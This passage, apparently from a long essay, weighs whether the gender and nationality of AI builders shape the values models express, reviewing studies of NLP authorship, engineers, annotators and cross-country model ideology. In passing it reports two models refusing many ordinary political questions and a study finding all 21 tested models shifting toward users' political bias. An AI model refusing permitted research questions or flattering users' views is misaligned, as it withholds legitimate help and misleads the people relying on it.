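If such efforts were changing the field, the mix of people publishing in it should eventually change too. The most useful recent count is in *NLP needs Diversity outside of ‘Diversity’* (Tint, 2025), a position paper that includes a small study. Tint chose twelve technical topics, such as machine translation and language models, and three related to fairness ("bias", "fairness" and "ethics"). For each of the 15, he searched the ACL Anthology, the society's online archive of papers, and took the 50 authors the search engine ranked most relevant, giving a sample of 750 different authors. He identified gender mainly from the pronouns in professional profiles and recorded the continent where each person worked.

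Women made up about 35 percent of the authors in the fairness topics (52 of 150) and 18 percent in the others (107 of 600). Their share varied widely by topic, with 40 percent in both question answering and bias but 8 percent in speech recognition. Each topic's figure is rough because it covers only 50 people, but the overall gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

The geographic imbalance was starker. Across the 15 topics, 314 authors worked in North America, 257 in Europe, 174 in Asia, three in Oceania, two in Africa and none in South America. Fairness research was more diverse in some ways, but only 10 percent of its authors worked in Asia, compared with 27 percent in the other topics.

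The row for language models may matter most to Mihalcea's argument, since 22 percent of the authors were women and none worked in Africa or South America. If the people who build AI influence its values, they presumably have the most influence when they design and train the models. More women in ethics research would not necessarily change that.

Tint suggests several feedback loops that could keep the pattern going. Students look for role models like themselves, find them in fairness research and go there. A topic with more women may also feel more welcoming, which attracts more women. Professors may favour students who resemble them. Money could also contribute. Tint cites a 2023 study by Mihalcea, Yiwen Ding and others that found leading women researchers more prominent at large technology companies than at universities. Tint also notes that company-funded work is more likely to discuss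 ethical risks. Language matters too, because as few as seven languages have wide support in datasets and models, and a researcher who wants to work on another one may have to study the gap first.

These explanations are plausible, but Tint did not test them. His data come from a single point in time, so they cannot establish a loop, which involves change over time. He acknowledges that people who have suffered from bias may simply find it a more interesting subject.

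Tint's sample also can't show whether the field is improving, because earlier figures count different people. The ACL's latest published membership data, from 2017, put women at 24 percent, and a 2020 study by Saif Mohammad estimated that about 29 percent of authors were women. Women made up 21 percent of Tint's 750, but he looked for prolific authors, who tend to be further into their careers. A student who joined a mentoring panel in 2021 would be unlikely to be among them yet. Tint calls the ACL's failure to publish newer figures unjustifiable, and it is hard to disagree, since without them nobody can tell whether the society's measures have worked.

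Such figures could also mislead us about AI Explorers, because Tint counts people by where they work. Mihalcea counts as North American, not Romanian, and a student from Kigali who wins a PhD place in Toronto with the program's help would count as North American too. The program could succeed for every participant and still leave the number of authors in Africa at two. Whether that matters depends on the program's aim. A Rwandan researcher in Toronto still knows things about Rwanda that her colleagues don't. But she can't teach students at home in the same way, and if she stays abroad, her university in Rwanda has lost one of the people best able to build a research group there.

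### What a mentor cannot provide

Mentoring can give students advice and contacts, but many also lack money, which is much harder to provide. In 2022 the organizers of diversity work at EMNLP, another of the field's main conferences, listed money as one of the biggest obstacles to attending. ALTA's *On increasing diversity and equity in our \*CL conferences* reproduces their notes, which add that three conferences that year had too little money to support everyone who needed help. One of them was ACL 2022, which Mihalcea had been responsible for getting started. In 2024 the Executive valued a free registration at about $600, not including flights or a hotel.

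The society had some money. Its 2021 online conference ended with a surplus of at least $104,000, judging by a 2025 vote on how to share it with an Asian partner federation. The society needs reserves because it has to pay large deposits on venues, but it could have spent part of the surplus on registrations. The whole Executive makes such decisions, and a president can at most press for them. Conferences do give subsidies, which their diversity chairs allocate.

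Mentors can do less about visas. The ACL's main in-person conferences in 2022 took place in Dublin, Seattle and Abu Dhabi. A student in Rwanda needed a visa for Dublin or Seattle, and research advice would not get them one. Online panels avoid the problem, as does attending a conference remotely, which ACL 2022 allowed. Students still face it if they join AURA or do a PhD abroad, the kind of move AI Explorers prepares people for.

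The ACL has also tried to reduce language barriers. At the Dublin conference, its diversity and inclusion chairs, Diab and Yifru, launched 60-60, a project to translate the field's scientific material into 60 languages. One attendee, in *Notes from ACL 2022* (2022), found the machine translation poor and the generated speech sometimes impossible to understand. The attendee doubted that anyone who could follow an ACL paper would be unable to read English, and wanted good translations of beginners' tutorials instead. That seems right. The mentoring panels also try to reach beginners, and a translated recording would help some of them more than a translated research paper.

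Lack of computing power may be the hardest obstacle, because it limits which research a newcomer can do. A mentor can steer a student towards a project that runs on a laptop, such as testing an existing model in a language its makers neglected. This is sensible advice and often leads to a good paper, but if most students without large computers follow it, they will end up studying the faults of models that other people build, which is close to the division of labour that Tint found. A funded PhD place at a rich university can solve the problem for one student at a time, but students who stay at home still need someone to pay for their computing.

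## Does the makeup of the builders change what AI values?

If Mihalcea's programs succeed, more women and more people from Africa and Latin America will build AI systems. Those systems might still give the same answers as today's about how to live. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether they would, but researchers have given engineers of different backgrounds the same task, trained models on different groups' ratings, and compared models made in different countries.

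### What might shape a model's values

A model's values are the preferences its answers reveal, such as how it weighs a career against duty to parents. Mihalcea and colleagues think builders influence these values because building a model takes many small judgments, which people make from experience. They trace some biases to how developers frame data collection, before annotators see any examples. In one of their vignettes, Chinasa sells African bath sponges online and finds that only one in a hundred image results for "sponge" looks like hers. A developer who grew up with such sponges would probably notice the gap at once, but others would have no reason to look for it. Developers are even more likely to miss assumptions about values that they all share.

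The main rival view is that data and training methods matter more than staff. A large model learns from more text than any team could read, and most companies collect much of that text from the same web. If a company replaced all its engineers but kept its data, annotators and methods, it would probably produce a very similar model. Buying better data is also quicker than changing a workforce.

Others would point to money and ownership, because an engineer who notices a problem still needs permission to fix it. Executives choose which customers to serve, owners can overrule the staff, and governments can overrule the owners. Maria, the Romanian founder in the WEIRD paper, faces this pressure even though she runs her own company.

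Even if local builders would bring a model closer to local values, the result could be bad, for example in a country where most people reject equal rights for women.

People choose the data, so the contrast between people and data is partly false. The important question is whether people of different backgrounds would choose differently.

### How a background could reach an answer

Suppose someone asks an assistant whether to take a job abroad and leave an ageing parent behind. The builders' backgrounds could affect the answer at several steps:

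| Step | How background might matter | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of problem | A team designs a career adviser for individuals, not an assistant for families | Apparently nothing |
| Data | Somebody picks the languages and websites | The effect of better data, but not whether different teams pick different data |
| Annotators | Somebody decides whom to hire and what to tell them | Differences between groups of annotators, and the effect on fairly small models |
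| Alignment | Somebody decides what to do when annotators disagree | The effect of the method, but not of who chooses it |
| Tests | A team may never ask people in Lagos what good advice would be | Apparently nothing |

Most of the evidence about people is therefore about annotators, who don't have to work for the company. In the WEIRD paper's terms, this evidence is more relevant to AI "with" everyone than to AI "by" everyone.

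### An experiment on engineers

Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, ran the most direct test of builders. They had about 400 machine-learning engineers each write an algorithm to predict people's maths test scores from details like those on a job application. Most were taking a university bootcamp, 60 were freelancers, and 29 percent were women.

The researchers randomly assigned some engineers training data with a skewed selection of people and others data without that flaw. Two more groups got the skewed data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and one of these also got a plain-language paper on how to correct for it. The researchers then ran the engineers' algorithms on 20,000 new people whose real scores they knew. They also altered only the gender on applications to see whether the predictions changed.

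Skewed data caused most of the bias. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, minority engineers, or engineers who showed little bias on a psychological test wrote less biased code. About a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers working harder when they had it. The reminder improved accuracy mainly by making predictions less erratic. The technical paper reduced bias among those who understood it, but most engineers didn't follow its advice.

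This counts against the simple idea that a woman engineer will catch a bias her male colleagues miss. But the experiment fixed the problem, the data and the test in advance, and on Mihalcea's argument, background could matter most in choosing those. It also included only about 115 women, so it could have missed a modest difference. And it dealt with maths scores, which have right answers, unlike the question about the ageing parent.

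One result does favour mixed teams. Algorithms written by different men tended to make similar errors, so averaging predictions from a man's algorithm and a woman's cancelled more error than averaging predictions from two men's. But the researchers combined the algorithms afterwards and did not study real teams.

### Do diverse groups solve problems better?

Scott Page, the social scientist whom Mihalcea and colleagues cite on diversity and innovation, popularised a formula that explains this result. When several people estimate the same quantity and you average their estimates:

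group's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the estimates

If the true value is 50 and two people both guess 40, their average is off by 10. If one guesses 40 and the other 60, each is still off by 10, but their average is right.

Page's better-known claim is a theorem he published with Lu Hong in 2004, often shortened to "diversity trumps ability". In their model, people search for the highest point in a landscape. Each person follows a method until they get stuck, and then a teammate continues from there. Hong and Page assume that nobody reaches the top from every starting point, that one searcher is the best on average, and that at every lower point somebody in the population can find a way up. Under these assumptions, a large enough group chosen at random from a large enough population will beat an equally large group of the best individuals. The best individuals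 in a huge population all use the same method, so they get stuck in the same places.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions, since copies of a searcher who gets stuck will obviously get stuck too. She also argued that the accompanying computer simulation showed the value of randomness, not diversity. Her criticism of the theorem seems right, but an AI company that hires only graduates of a few similar programs may be uncomfortably close to a team of copies.

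A bigger problem for Mihalcea's purposes is that the theorem assumes everyone agrees on which solutions are better. People who disagree about whether a daughter should stay with her parent have no such agreement. The averaging formula also assumes there is a correct answer. Page's results can support the claim that people with different methods solve a shared problem better, but they can't show that a diverse team will give a model better values. They also concern differences in how people think, which may not closely match differences in sex or nationality.

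### Who rates the answers

Mihalcea's group has looked for differences between male and female annotators and mostly found none. In *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks* (2022), Biester, Sharma and colleagues examined ratings of the emotion in headlines, the similarity of words, the sentiment of posts and what a writer believed to be true. They shuffled the annotators' gender labels up to 10,000 times to see how often chance produced gaps as large as the real ones. Only the sentiment ratings differed significantly, with men choosing middling labels such as "somewhat positive" more often. Women agreed with other women no more than with men, even on the word ratings, where the researchers had included some words that men and women tend to associate differently. However, the headline data came from only three men and three women, and Biester and colleagues warn against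 extending the result to every task or group.

Individuals differ much more. In *You Are What You Annotate*, another study from Mihalcea's group, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had models learn a profile of each annotator and use it to predict that person's labels. The predictions improved on six of eight datasets, but the method gave essentially no benefit for annotators the model had never seen. The researchers could say little about why people differed, because only one of the larger datasets had public information on the annotators' backgrounds.

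Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, also found that background had only small effects on judgments about offensive language, where one might expect it to matter most. Across three datasets, no single demographic trait explained more than 6.2 percent of the variation in how people rated the same text. Agreement rates for pairs of annotators from the same group and pairs from different groups differed by at most 3.1 percentage points.

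Small differences can still add up. Wang and colleagues treat each rating as the sum of three parts:

rating = general opinion + group's shift + individual quirk

When you average the ratings of *n* people, the variance from individual quirks shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, but a shift that the whole group shares stays the same size. With ten annotators, the quirks will probably outweigh the shared shift, and with ten thousand they nearly cancel out. The makeup of a large pool of annotators can therefore matter even if you could hardly guess one annotator's sex from her ratings. If engineers' decisions behave like ratings, you can probably predict little about what a dozen engineers will decide from their demographics.

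In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested whether differences between groups of raters carry over to the trained model. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate AI answers on topics related to gender, and men rated the answers 18 percent less toxic than women did. They then trained seven models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Training on women's ratings instead of men's improved the toxicity results by 3.4 percentage points. Emotional awareness improved by 5.0 points with liberals' ratings instead of conservatives', and by 4.7 with White raters' instead of Black raters'. Together with the null results from Mihalcea's group, this suggests that an annotator's gender matters more when the subject is gender.

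Ali and colleagues found that technical choices had stronger effects. For instance, keeping every rater's score reduced toxicity about 53 percent more than taking a majority vote. We can't directly compare that relative figure with the differences in percentage points, but it supports the view that method matters a great deal. The result doesn't rule out the builders' influence, because they choose the method. A team that has often been outvoted might be more reluctant to discard minority opinions, but nobody seems to have tested this.

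### Models from different countries

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, and then had each model rate how favourable its own description was. The ratings varied with the language of the question and the region where the model was made. Western models, for example, gave relatively favourable descriptions of figures associated with minority rights and equality, while models from Arab countries gave relatively unfavourable ones.

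The title claims more than the study shows, since Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify causes. They questioned each model only in languages it supports, so the regional averages may still partly reflect language. Law is another possible cause, because China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", and companies there must comply whatever their engineers believe.

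Comparisons within a country avoid some of these problems. In English, Google's Gemini favoured figures with progressive values, while xAI's Grok favoured those who stressed national sovereignty. The two companies hire in much the same labour market, so their engineers' nationality is unlikely to explain the gap. It could come from their data, their instructions to annotators or their owners' wishes. In China, Alibaba's and Baidu's models also differed, though both companies face the same law. Buyl and colleagues suspect that Baidu built its model for the home market and Alibaba for an international one. This is a guess about motives, but if correct, it would support the view that commercial incentives matter most.

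Those models date from 2024 and are now history. Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, a study that Mihalcea co-wrote, tested eight models available in spring 2025, which newer ones have since replaced too. The researchers asked each model, in English and Mandarin, 39 questions about the leader of every country, and scored its approval from −1 to 1. They also asked for role models of 222 nationalities. Averaging their results for the five American and two Chinese models gives:

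| Maker's country | Language | Extra approval for democratic leaders | Authoritarian share of political role models |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | English | 0.17 | 35% |
| China | English | 0.19 | 34% |
| United States | Mandarin | 0.14 | 43% |
| China | Mandarin | 0.08 | 42% |

Switching to Mandarin raised the authoritarian share of role models by about eight points, whichever country the model came from, while the maker's country made a difference of two points at most. The results for leaders are less clear. Chinese models favoured democratic leaders slightly more than American models did in English, but less in Mandarin. That reversal may mean little, because there were only two Chinese models and they differed from each other in Mandarin by more than the two countries' averages did. The American models Claude and Grok also refused many of the questions about leaders.

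The study also makes the vignette about Petru and Ceaușescu look less far-fetched. Authoritarian figures, including Fidel Castro and Bashar al-Assad, made up about 14 percent of all role models named in English. Specifying that a role model should be a good example reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

A model's judgments may not resemble those of the people who made it. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared small models' content moderation judgments with those of human annotators. On one dataset, a model from the American company Meta came closest to men aged 30 to 50 from the Indian cultural sphere, and one from Alibaba came closest to young men from Arab cultures.

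All such measurements depend on how the researchers question the models. La Banca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization*, reported on a Brazilian study in which all 21 models tested shifted towards the user's bias. A model that adapts this readily may not have one fixed set of values that its builders could have shaped.

### When local values conflict with human rights

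Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, asked what a model less aligned with Western values would be like. They put questions from the World Values Survey to five models that are now old, and measured how closely the answers matched public opinion in 66 countries. Three models then judged whether each answer violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or the regional charters of Asia, Africa and the Arab world. These judgments matched human ones 91 percent of the time on a sample of 150 answers.

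Zhou and colleagues conclude that less WEIRD models carry a greater risk of violating human rights. An answer from BLOOM, the least WEIRD of the five models, agreed that "a man who cannot father children is not a real man". BLOOM's answers violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights 15.6 percent of the time, compared with 11.9 percent for GPT-4.

But the pattern depends heavily on those two models. GPT-3.5, among the most WEIRD, had a rate of 13.9 percent, nearly the same as the much less WEIRD Qwen's 14.0 percent. Llama-3 was more WEIRD than Qwen and did worse, at 14.7 percent. Under the Asian charter, both less WEIRD models did better than GPT-3.5 and Llama-3. Some of the violations are also doubtful. The judges counted as a violation a model's statement that opposition candidates are "fairly often" kept from running, which describes an abuse without approving of it.

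BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers from some 70 countries, built BLOOM, which is perhaps the closest thing yet to a large model made by everyone. BLOOM might be less WEIRD because of who built it, but they also trained it on text in 46 languages, and we can't separate the two explanations. BLOOM did worse than GPT-4 on human rights, but we can't blame that on its diversity, since GPT-4 was newer and far more capable.

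The conflict of values is real, even if these numbers are weak evidence for it. In the survey, 91 percent of New Zealanders said that a man is never justified in beating his wife, compared with 23 percent of people in Tajikistan. A model that matched Tajik opinion would hedge on the question and serve Tajik women badly. Asian, African and Arab governments also have their own human rights charters, so calling such rights a Western imposition is too simple.

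Mihalcea could fairly reply that hiring a Tajik engineer is different from copying a Tajik opinion poll. The engineer might be a woman who rejects the majority view and knows better than anyone in California how to argue against it. But this reply weakens the link between the builders' backgrounds and local values. AI engineers are unusual people in any country, so a company can't assume that they speak for everyone else there.

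Zhou and colleagues suggest using a method called Constitutional AI to write human rights principles into training, and taking public feedback on those principles. They expect this to help only in part. Someone must write the principles and decide how they apply to a family quarrel, so the builders' judgment still affects the result.

### A test of differently composed teams

A direct test would need many teams of equal skill and experience, some with members from one background and others with members from several. One team of each kind would not be enough, because individuals differ so much. Every team would get the same base model, pool of data and budget. Unlike the engineers in Cowgill's experiment, the teams would decide which data to use, whom to hire as annotators, how to handle disagreement and what to test.

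People from the groups that would use the models would then judge the answers without knowing which team built which model. Researchers should report the judgments of women and minorities separately, because otherwise a team could score well by pleasing only the local majority. They should also give some otherwise similar teams worse data, or instructions to serve richer customers, to compare the effects of staff, data and incentives on the same scale.

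Training a frontier model from scratch for each team would cost far too much, but each team could afford to adapt a small open model. If Nigerian judges preferred the models built by teams with Nigerian members, even when every team could hire Nigerian annotators, that would be strong evidence that the makeup of the team matters. If they showed no preference, companies could probably get the same benefit from better data and annotators without changing which engineers they hire.
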